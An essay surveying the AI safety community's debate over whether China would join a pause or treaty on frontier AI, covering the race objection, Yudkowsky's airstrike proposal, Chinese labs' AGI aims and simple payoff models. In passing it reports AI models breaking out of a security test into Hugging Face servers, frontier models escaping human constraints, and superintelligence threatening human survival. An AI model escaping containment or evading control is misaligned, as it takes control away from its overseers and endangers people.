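# Would China join an AI pause or treaty? The debate in the AI safety community

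## The objection that China would not stop, and the first replies to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, train these models by running enormous amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, often for months. The chips and data centers used to train and run AI models are called compute. Since 2023, many researchers and campaigners have called for a pause in training more capable models, whether by one company, one country or all. Most of them want governments to write the pause into a treaty with verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. The usual reply, the race objection, is that the West cannot slow AI because China would carry on and take the lead.

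People who want a halt mostly worry about future AI systems. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at such work, might follow soon after. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment, and a superintelligence with other goals could kill everyone. Estimates of this risk vary widely. The *FAQ* of the campaign group PauseAI gives a range of 2% to 97% for AI safety researchers, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers overall, it gives an average of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI adds that both sets of figures may reflect who chooses to work in each field.

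### The argument and its four forms

Written out as premises, the race objection goes like this:

1. Slowing frontier AI means slowing America, because nearly all the leading companies are there.
2. America cannot slow unless China does.
3. China will not.

It follows that nobody can slow frontier AI, or at least that Washington should not try. Few people dispute the first premise, so the debate is about the other two. People who defend those two may have quite different worries.

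The simplest worry is that China would refuse to sign. In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* listed among common objections that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". In September 2026 the technology analyst Lian Jye Su described China as "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In November President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But while the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal ran a stark warning about human survival that month, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found no call to slow down in it.

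Others may expect China to sign readily and then cheat, which is a worry about verification. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman (2026) writes that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is restrained too.

In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if America pauses and China does not, America will end the pause where it began, with China closer behind. How much this matters depends on the size of America's lead. With a two-year lead, the West could in theory pause for just under two years and stay ahead, though Alexander admitted that nobody may know how long the lead is or when dangerous AI is about to appear. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated the lead at one to two years, on the grounds that America had about ten times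 as much compute.

The fourth form of the objection is that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, which must be true for losing the lead to be a disaster. People can hold this view and still think AI is dangerous. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) called AGI the most powerful weapon man will ever have made. He concluded that "We must beat China" and that we must have reliable control over the weapon, which he said we were not on track to have. He rejected both shutting everything down and simply going for it, and proposed a crash program of alignment research, with independent monitoring of the labs. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* makes a related argument against the 2023 pause letter, that the race has no clear endpoint and even a brief gap in capabilities could have lasting consequences for the side that is behind.

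Alexander gave an early reply that disputes the second premise. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) he asked who won the electricity race. Perhaps Edison did, but every developed country now has electricity and the balance of power hardly moved. If AI is like electricity, coming second does little harm. Coming second is disastrous only if AI can improve itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. Alignment also matters most in that case, because nobody would have time to correct the system between one version and the next, and the winner would probably lose control of it along with everyone else.

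This is a good answer to people who call AI an ordinary technology and also insist on winning, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who insisted on winning but thought AI was far from ordinary. Alexander conceded that AI might tip "a badly timed war", and that a brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons was enough to end one. A weapon can be decisive for a year or two even if it does not rapidly improve itself.

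### The TIME letter and enforcement by airstrike

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories of the *FLI open letter* (2023) included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The letter did not name any country, but it said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

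Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years on the dangers of superintelligence, did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little. He wrote in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years or more, and that humanity would not get a second try. He therefore wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that states should shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and track all GPU sales. They should also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient, and make immediate agreements to keep the work from moving abroad.

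Yudkowsky wrote only briefly about China. If the policy starts in America, he wrote, "China needs to see that the U.S. is not seeking an advantage" and is trying to prevent something that would kill people in both countries. He wanted diplomats to avoid framing anything as a conflict between national interests. This addresses the possibility that China would hold back out of suspicion. For a government that understood the danger and built the AI anyway, he proposed force. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and they should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

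These lines drew most of the attention. Vice, for example, headlined its story *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI* (2023). A more careful objection appeared in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), a thread on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One participant had defended the letter as a call for enforceable treaties. Another replied that it went considerably further, since Yudkowsky was proposing to attack any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed up.

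Yudkowsky replied to his critics on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo on their first use. He meant that the allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data center by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He argued that they should announce this well in advance, since both world wars had begun partly because it was unclear what would make countries fight. He acknowledged that most agreements, including the one on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the countries that sign them, and that a declared intent to strike non-signatories would be extraordinary. The nearest precedent he cited was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan, but he argued that it was at least possible, unlike a plan that needed every country on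 Earth to sign voluntarily.

He imagined Britain, America and China agreeing on the danger, with Russia as the holdout. In that case, the coalition could use the threat of force to deal with countries outside it. But if China were the holdout, the threat would mean bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed great power, which probably wouldn't reassure many people who worry about Chinese AI. The airstrike clause therefore does little to answer the main form of the race objection, because it assumes China has already agreed.

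### Mowshowitz on both letters

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, commented on the two letters within days and was milder than Yudkowsky about both the danger and the remedy. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2023) thought a six-month pause would barely slow anything, because labs could keep collecting data, refining their existing models and building products on them, then train the next model six months later with better methods. The leaders would therefore keep most of their lead. He conceded that a longer pause was different and needed careful thought.

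Mowshowitz saw the letter as practice in coordination. He thought people often fail to coordinate because they don't expect others to, and that a small success might change that. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz treated as the unofficial leader of the opposition, had warned about losing to China. Mowshowitz pointed out that at most four organizations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, and that the letter asked them to agree among themselves, without a law. He also argued that training was the right thing to restrict because it is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialized equipment, whereas almost any group can build on an existing model. China or anyone else could much more easily ignore a rule aimed at a later stage.

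Mowshowitz discussed China more directly in a second post, on Yudkowsky's TIME letter. He wrote that the letter's proposal was the only sane one given what Yudkowsky believed about the risk. Mowshowitz was less certain of doom, but he supported international limits on the size of training runs and expected that states could enforce them with little chance of bombing anything. He was also "far more optimistic" than most people he talked to about a deal with China, because a deal would serve both the country and its Communist Party. Assuming that China would necessarily spoil a deal seemed odd to him if America was willing to make the sacrifice.

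It is fair to shift the burden of proof this way, because people who raise the race objection often treat China's refusal as too obvious to need evidence. But Mowshowitz offered little evidence of his own. A deal is in China's interest if large training runs really might kill everyone, but Chinese leaders may not believe that they might.

### Mutual and unilateral pauses

By the autumn of 2023, the people arguing about a pause had several different proposals in mind, which differed a good deal in what they required of China. Alexander sorted them after an online debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. A leading lab could in theory use up its lead on safety work just before dangerous AI arrives, without anyone else's consent. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, with hostile measures such as chip export bans only for countries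 that would neither cooperate nor regulate AI themselves. Alexander thought an outright stop lasting decades would take "a diplomatic miracle" or some form of coercion, because China's own chips would eventually be good enough.

Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She predicted that if only some countries paused, the least careful researchers would move to labs in the others, or at least work for them remotely, and those countries would use the opportunity to advance quickly. As they caught up, the paused countries would face growing pressure to lift the pause and would probably restart in a rush.

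After the debate, Manheim thought that many opponents had been attacking a proposal that supporters never made. Alexander later made the same complaint in a comic dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026). In it, a supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China, open to inspection and enforceable by both sides. The opponent replies that America must not pause unilaterally, that is, without a promise that others will follow. The supporter explains that nobody is suggesting this and offers better objections: China might refuse, it might cheat, or the world might lose the benefits of AI. The opponent ignores these and keeps denouncing a unilateral pause until someone cuts the microphone.

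The dialogue is effective because Alexander can quote the people in question. In his book, Yudkowsky asks for enough major powers to say they are willing to halt so that none would be at a disadvantage. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a recent round of protests, wants a conditional pause, which would start or continue only if others also paused. Company leaders would agree to it first, then America and China, then everyone else. PauseAI says it is "primarily asking for an international pause" under a treaty that China must sign too. It adds that China regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country and was the only one to raise the possibility of a pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI.

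PauseAI's position is more mixed than the quotation suggests. Its formal proposal (PauseAI 2024) also says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States or California. In the next paragraph, PauseAI concedes that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. It therefore wants a global treaty, with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. So the biggest protest group in the field would welcome an American pause that came first. Alexander's "almost nobody" is about right for what advocates mainly ask for, but it slightly overstates the case if applied to everything they have written.

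Critics can fairly reply that asking for a mutual pause does not show that one is possible. Asking for one also grants the second premise of the race objection, that America should not slow alone, so the argument depends entirely on whether China would join and keep its word. Alexander's supporter admits that neither is certain. Manheim found the record of arms control mildly encouraging, since some treaties had limited weapons and slowed their spread. But Gerald Monroe, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to the many countries that built nuclear weapons regardless, and persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought.

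The details of a pause also raise problems. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, put questions to pause advocates that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). He asked what goal the two governments would have to reach, who would decide that they had reached it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so. He also asked whether America would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and AI labs in third countries, and whether it would have to take away its AI researchers' passports. Alexander's supporter partly answers the first question, since the two sides would agree beforehand on "red lines" that trigger the pause and "green lines" for winding it down, but nobody would be there to settle a disagreement about whether a line had been crossed. The questions about third countries raise Belrose's worry again, which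 a treaty between two governments would not address. Alexander had already raised another problem, that China could keep improving its chips during a ban on training and be better placed when the ban ended.

Not all campaigners claim that the odds are good. David Gould of PauseAI Australia says his gut estimate of the chance of a pause treaty started at about 15% and has risen with recent events, though to nowhere near 50%. Alexander's supporter asks for two steps that make sense even at those odds: putting the offer to Beijing now, and working out a preliminary framework that would be ready for both governments to use if an AI accident frightened them into wanting one.

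## Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

Several groups shape China's AI development, though people who say that China would never stop often treat the country as a single actor pursuing superintelligence. Party leaders set priorities and can direct money and chips. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train the models, and a fairly small number of Chinese researchers study how AI could go wrong. Any of these groups might want AGI without caring who gets there first, or try hard to keep up with America without believing in superintelligence at all.

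### Doubts about a Chinese race

On the EA Forum, a user called DMMF complained that people objected in nearly every discussion of a pause that China would keep racing, and that nobody seriously challenged this claim. DMMF found it far from obvious, arguing that China had trouble getting advanced chips and little history of inventing cutting-edge technology, and that powerful AI might threaten the Chinese Communist Party. DMMF asked for arguments that China would go ahead even if Western labs stopped.

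The replies contained more opinion than evidence. One participant thought Party leaders already took global catastrophes seriously, and cited Xi Jinping's phrase "community of common destiny" and Chinese science fiction films in which China rescues humanity. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, dismissed the official talk of safe AI as "sour grapes". This participant argued that Chinese leaders could promise restraint without giving anything up because they had nothing significant to deploy, and that if they got close to AGI they would promise to lead the world into it instead. A third said the answer depended on the time frame, since China very likely couldn't build AGI in a year but probably could in a century.

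Films and slogans are poor evidence of what a government would do with a particular technology. The sour-grapes argument can at least be tested, because if it is right, warnings from Beijing should fade as Chinese AI improves. So far the warnings have grown blunter, but Chinese labs still trail American ones, so it is too early to call the argument wrong.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI came up only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended that the US race to build it.

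Lovely also looked at the 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the often-quoted goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The plan's target for the AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion, while a commercial forecast for the Chinese market that year was $155 billion. He saw this as ordinary industrial ambition, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a year. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

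Lovely showed that a commission with every reason to publish evidence that China was rushing to build AGI had published none. He said explicitly that he wasn't asserting the opposite, that China was *not* rushing to build it. The 2017 plan helps his case less than it might seem, because officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT. It can show what leaders wanted their bureaucracy to work on at the time, but not what they thought of AGI in 2024.

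Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known on LessWrong, a discussion site central to this debate, replied by citing Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time China hawk. Hsu had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Beijing and Shanghai. By Gwern's account, he found no interest in an arms race. People there expected China to be a fast follower, copying what the leader had shown to work. They thought it would catch up a few years later and make more money from AI than the Americans, much as BYD did with electric cars after Tesla. Nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic backing from China's top leaders.

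If that was right, Gwern asked, what would America do after winning? Once America showed off AGI, Xi would realize his mistake and order the crash program that China had lacked, knowing that AGI was possible and increasingly how to build it. American racing could therefore prompt China to start racing too. America would have about a year to sabotage Chinese AI, bomb it, buy China off, or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that the people who wanted to race had chosen any of these.

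The argument about what happens after winning doesn't depend on Hsu, but the claim of Chinese apathy does, and Gwern made it sound more certain than Hsu had. An EA Forum reader checked the transcript of Hsu's podcast and found that he had described "quiet confidence" that China was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Hsu also mentioned national plans to build data centers and make the chips for them. Private conversations like Hsu's can reveal attitudes that nobody would publish. But he couldn't say much about whom he had met, most readers got his impressions from Gwern, and confident investors may not know what the Politburo has decided.

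### "China wants to win"

A LessWrong user working in China gave a gloomier account in 2023, after Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI. Some Western readers, including Yudkowsky, had taken the guidelines as a hopeful sign for a treaty. The user thought this was wishful, because the guidelines covered the training and data of AI products and didn't show that China wanted a treaty, just as regulating nuclear power at home doesn't show that a country wants nuclear disarmament. The user also argued that a Chinese scientist wouldn't tell a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe Americans wanted a treaty while their own government was trying to cripple Chinese AI. The user wrote that "China wants to win" but left the argument for that claim to another post.

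The user knew more about safety researchers than about the Politburo. Only one group in China was doing technical alignment work, and its founder paid for all of it personally. The user saw no field after five years of attempts to build one. Colleagues didn't deny the danger and said they would consider moving to a company working on it if the pay was good, but they then went back to their tasks. One critic complained that the user's post cited almost no evidence. Another commenter, who had done business in China, thought its leaders might be easier to persuade than Western ones because most of them had trained as engineers.

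By 2025 DeepSeek had released models that anyone could download and that rivaled American ones on many tests. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025), a LessWrong user collected old predictions and accused the community of being confidently wrong, always in the same direction. One prediction came from Connor Leahy, who campaigns against building superintelligence and had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. The user asked how many people had supported a pause because they believed only Western labs mattered.

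The post fairly complained that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI too far behind to matter. One reader strongly upvoted it and agreed, but added that it didn't follow that a Western pause would fail because China wouldn't join, which was still only the post's theory. Another asked whether China would prefer an AGI race with America to an agreed pause. The original poster answered that there was now proof that China wasn't pausing. That was true, but American companies weren't pausing either, and Washington hadn't offered a mutual pause, so China hadn't refused one.

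Lovely, whom the post had also criticized, replied that DeepSeek's models were impressive but hadn't advanced the absolute frontier. He thought that America wasn't racing toward AGI either, although some American companies were. When the poster asked him for a test, he said that a racing government would do something dramatic, such as moving large amounts of compute into projects that it owned or contracted. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which almost half of China's AI compute ends up working for one collective. The poster thought this test was too strict because China could catch up without centralizing anything. Lovely conceded that part of Gwern's comment had aged badly and that DeepSeek had probably made the Party more interested in AGI.

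Outsiders could look for the result of Lovely's test, whereas total spending is harder to interpret because a data center built for AGI looks much like one built to run chatbots and factory software. On the EA Forum, *Please don't win the AI race* treats Beijing's commitments to AI as a sign that it understands the unparalleled power of superintelligence, but a government that expected AI to be about as useful as electricity would also make large commitments.

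Leahy defended himself by saying that only Americans had been stoking a race when he spoke, and that others had since joined in, which he had been trying to prevent. Gwern had much the same worry, but neither showed that Chinese labs would have held back if American labs had been quieter.

### What the laboratories are aiming at

By late 2026, at least some Chinese companies appeared to be aiming at AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. Others talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Zhipu, for instance, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists whether China was pursuing AGI. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Chinese firms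 took AGI more seriously than most people believed, and called himself an outlier for thinking so.

Chorzempa added that these labs see themselves as fast followers in safety too. The labs believe the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can use the results. If they are wrong, a Chinese lab could reach dangerous AI with very little safety work of its own.

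Executives have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors and recruits, so a company's public statements are only moderate evidence of its plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was also speaking to investors in May 2026, but in a closed-door meeting that lasted nearly four hours. A record of the meeting spread online in July. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the record by October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). However, an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it to the newspaper National Business Daily, which published a long digest by Li and Wen, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026). DeepSeek also suspended a funding round after the remarks went viral, according to Stanciuc's *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026).

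Liang told the investors that DeepSeek worked only on the main line toward AGI. He wouldn't make video generators, which he thought had little to do with intelligence, and he regarded consumer and business products as by-products. Other remarks appear in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection whose wording may differ slightly from the original. Liang says he is certain that he will achieve AGI if he can keep his team stable. He wants each model, first of all, to help DeepSeek build the next one. He expects today's agents to be followed by models that can keep learning on the job, then by a gradual "singularity" in which models can do everything people can, including AI research, and finally by robots.

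So at least one leading Chinese lab wants AGI, partly by way of AI that builds AI. It is less clear whether the lab is racing. In Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a summary of the same record, Liang says that his staff seldom work overtime because research needs a relaxed environment. He also promises to publish even his strongest model, since he sees no benefit in keeping it closed. He is unlikely to be seeking superintelligence to dominate rivals if he plans to give it to them.

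Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind America and had a twentieth of the compute, equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. On Lovely's test, this shortage is some evidence that the government isn't gathering China's chips for a national AGI project, since DeepSeek would be an obvious place to send them. The government could still have a secret project somewhere else, or start one later.

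One of Liang's researchers, Liu Shengyu, feels more pressure to race. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. In a September blog post, partly translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he expected AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He then made the race objection from the Chinese side, arguing that even if he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu especially didn't want Anthropic to control AGI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

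Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly from robots that learn in the physical world, whereas Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion in software. Qian suspects that each side imagines a future based on its own strengths, which are chips for America and robot manufacturing for China. Liang only partly fits this pattern, since he expects AI to accelerate AI research before robots arrive. Thompson also notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

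jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This would make them less determined to win no matter what. It might also make them harder to stop, because a company that expects only a very useful product has little reason to give it up.

### How Chinese readers take Western warnings

Chinese readers can find most of the Western arguments about superintelligence fairly easily. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 61 Chinese sources on four prominent Western essays, including *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The coverage was mostly serious and sympathetic, though in 85% of the sources the writers took no position on the essay. It estimated that coverage of those two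 essays had reached over a million readers each. Little of that coverage came from state-affiliated outlets, and the paper concluded that the state had no coherent narrative about superintelligence.

The sources left out much of the politics. Only 43% of them mentioned competition between America and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. Another translator translated "CCP" as "large state entities". The fellow attributed this mainly to self-censorship by editors and contributors, along with readers' greater interest in technology.

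Similar coverage continued through the summer. Yu's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), published on Sina Finance, explains existential risk and longtermism in plain language and goes through Aschenbrenner's forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) dramatically retells an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, with the message that no lab has really solved how to monitor or align advanced AI.

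Many people in China find warnings about AI remote and distinctly Western, and trust the state to keep control, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). They think that if an AI went rogue, officials could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. Someone who believes this could see little point in a pause without being reckless.

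Others distrust the people giving the warnings. In the comments on Liu's post and on Chinese tech forums, Zhang found readers calling Amodei an alarmist and Anthropic "techno-fascist". Chinese technologists had thought Americans shared their utopian and businesslike outlook, and were discovering that some Americans believed they were fighting a new Cold War. Earlier in the summer, Zhang had told a well-traveled Chinese conference-goer that Amodei supports export controls because he wants democracies to dominate AI. The man was baffled that the reason could be so simple. Translators who left out the passages about China may have made the discovery more of a shock.

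Several new projects are trying to bring AI safety writing to China, partly to prepare the ground for an international pause. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomes them but expects them to run into deep cynicism about people's motives and a nationalism rooted in the memory of foreign humiliation. The post relies, as alkjash admits, on "intuitions and anecdotes", mostly from older emigrants and Chinese entertainment. Zhang's examples suggest the same obstacles.

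Chinese scientists probably have a better chance of persuading officials than foreigners do. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues for studying them separately because not all policy comes from Xi and Beijing doesn't fully control the companies. Safety researchers are more visible than they were in 2023. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In April Zeng and another leading academic, Xue Lan, took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Their prominence shows that the subject is respectable, but it doesn't show that anyone in power has accepted their conclusions.

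### What Party publications tell officials

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Thompson that Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries. China's biggest AI policy of recent years is "AI+", meaning AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and other such pairings. Sheehan thought China's leaders now cared about AI far more than any other technology. But they have not been drawn in the same way as Americans to treat every new result as a sign of how close AGI is. As a current national policy, AI+ is fairly good evidence that China's leaders want money and effort to go into spreading AI throughout the economy. They could want this whether or not they also want superintelligence.

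The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has meanwhile become more open about the dangers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong (2026) wrote on the journal's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the incident, and wrote that the right response was to speed up governance as AI develops, and by no means to refuse to develop or use it.

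The journal itself went further on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the passage about AI's goals is hard to read as anything milder than what Western researchers fear.

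The warning takes up one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the damage done by export controls. Qing Yuan recommends balancing development with security, leaving industry room to experiment, setting red lines and keeping AI under human control, but does not suggest slowing down. Lee (2026) noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Xi had not agreed to slow anything at his September summit with Trump either.

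jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. An article in *Qiushi* shows what officials can safely read and repeat, which matters in a system where weird ideas can be risky to voice, but it can't show what Xi believes or would sign. The editors did not treat the warning about human survival as a slip. They kept it when they reprinted the first part of the essay by itself on the journal's website on 27 November, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

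## What terms China might accept

Even Chinese leaders who believed the warnings in *Qiushi* would weigh a pause against what they expected to gain by continuing to develop AI. Their decision would also depend on how far they could trust or verify that America had stopped, and on which side had more leverage, including what America could do to them if they refused.

### An illustrative example

The numbers are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter. Suppose China values winning the race at 100, a mutual pause at 60, losing at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If either country races, catastrophe follows with probability p. The table gives the average value of each outcome to China, first for an even race and then for one that China has only a 20% chance of winning.

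| | America pauses | America races, even odds | America races, China has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China pauses | 60 | 20(1−p) | 20(1−p) |
| China races | 100(1−p) | 60(1−p) | 36(1−p) |

If America verifiably pauses, China does better to pause too when the risk p is above 0.4, because racing alone is then worth less to China, at 100(1−p), than a mutual pause, at 60. If America races, China races too, since pausing would let America win. If each side is equally likely to win, a mutual race is worth 60(1−p) to China, which is less than a mutual pause at any risk above zero. China could therefore prefer a mutual pause and still race because it expects America to race.

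If China's chance of winning falls to 20%, a mutual race is worth only 36(1−p) to China, so a mutual pause looks even better, provided the pause is still worth 60. If the pause instead freezes China in second place, and China values that at 30, China prefers a mutual race whenever p is below 1/6. With an even chance of winning, it would reject the same pause whenever p is below 1/2.

### Signing to protect the Party

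China might have reasons to sign that have nothing to do with extinction. When the LessWrong user in China wrote in 2023 that the country wanted to win, one commenter replied with a self-described cynical case for a treaty. Chinese regulators seemed to regard AI as a threat to stability, and American AI could threaten it as much as Chinese AI. If Washington offered to block training of big new models in return for the same promise, Beijing might well agree. China wouldn't need safety researchers to comply, because it would only have to stop building the models.

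If this argument is right, winning is worth less to China than the example assumes. If unrest lowered that value from 100 to 70, China would join an American pause at any p above about 14%.

The user replied that chatbots weren't much of a threat to stability, since people must submit a real ID to post on Chinese sites. The user also said that a tie would amount to a loss for China. Another commenter asked why, in that case, regulators had proposed rules that would make large models harder to train. But a government can want to control what chatbots tell people without wanting to give up the technology. The commenter's argument was probably stronger in 2023, before the Party made spreading AI through the economy a national policy.

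A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that neither the US nor the Chinese government would knowingly let a company build AI that nobody could control, since it could remove them from power. Each would ban such systems at home out of self-interest, and both would then want to stop everyone else from building them. A second participant thought the two governments would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other was pausing too. A third asked why that condition was necessary, since a government convinced that superintelligence would destroy it should stop development regardless of what its rival did.

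The third participant is right only if a country's own project adds to the danger. In the example, one racer is as dangerous as two, so China gains no safety by stopping alone. If Chinese leaders thought their labs were the most likely to lose control of AI, they would have a reason to stop first.

The American and Chinese governments have made one agreement about AI. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that this is a model for harder agreements, because Beijing is far less likely to accept limits on developing AI. It also notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have not experienced a comparable crisis.

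### Checking instead of trusting

Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress argued that a deal to slow frontier AI by agreed limits without stopping it ("pacing") would require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. This is plausible if each side can see what the other is doing, but how much that helps depends on p. If p is above 0.4, China wants to pause if America does, so good evidence of an American pause should be enough. When p is below 0.4, China would rather race if America pauses, and the same evidence makes racing more tempting.

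A deal can still hold at lower risks if America would catch China cheating and start racing again. Suppose the risk p is 10%, and that China would gain no head start from cheating if it were caught. If China had a 50% chance of winning the renewed race, it would keep its word only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 83%. If its chance of winning were only 20%, that threshold would fall to 52%. A weaker China would therefore be easier to hold to an agreement, even with imperfect inspections.

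An EA Forum user tried a similar calculation from the American side in 2024, using a simulation to allow for uncertainty. The user assigned a value of 1 to an international consortium building transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the world) and 0 to extinction. The user valued an American victory in a race at 0.95 on average, a Chinese victory at 0.8, and China building the AI alone while America stayed out at 0.85. The user put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if America won a race, 20% if China won, 15% if China built it alone and 2% under the consortium.

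The user was surprised that racing scored slightly higher than standing aside, averaging 0.754 against 0.722. Trying to bring China into the consortium instead averaged 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The user concluded that such advocacy was worthwhile if it had at least a 20% chance of success, although these averages imply a break-even point of about 13%.

These margins are too small to support strong conclusions. The user's own estimate of the risk was about 55%, not the 10% that the model assigned to an American victory. The model also treated diplomacy and racing as alternatives. One commenter, who wanted an international project, replied that America could keep racing until China signed. If China knew that America would never compete in response, it would have less reason to cooperate.

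Another commenter said the model left out the most important consideration. If both governments would rather go slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. Repeated dealings can help, because each side can punish the other later. But if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation survives more easily if another round always seems likely, but a country close to superintelligence might think it was about to play the last one.

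### Second place

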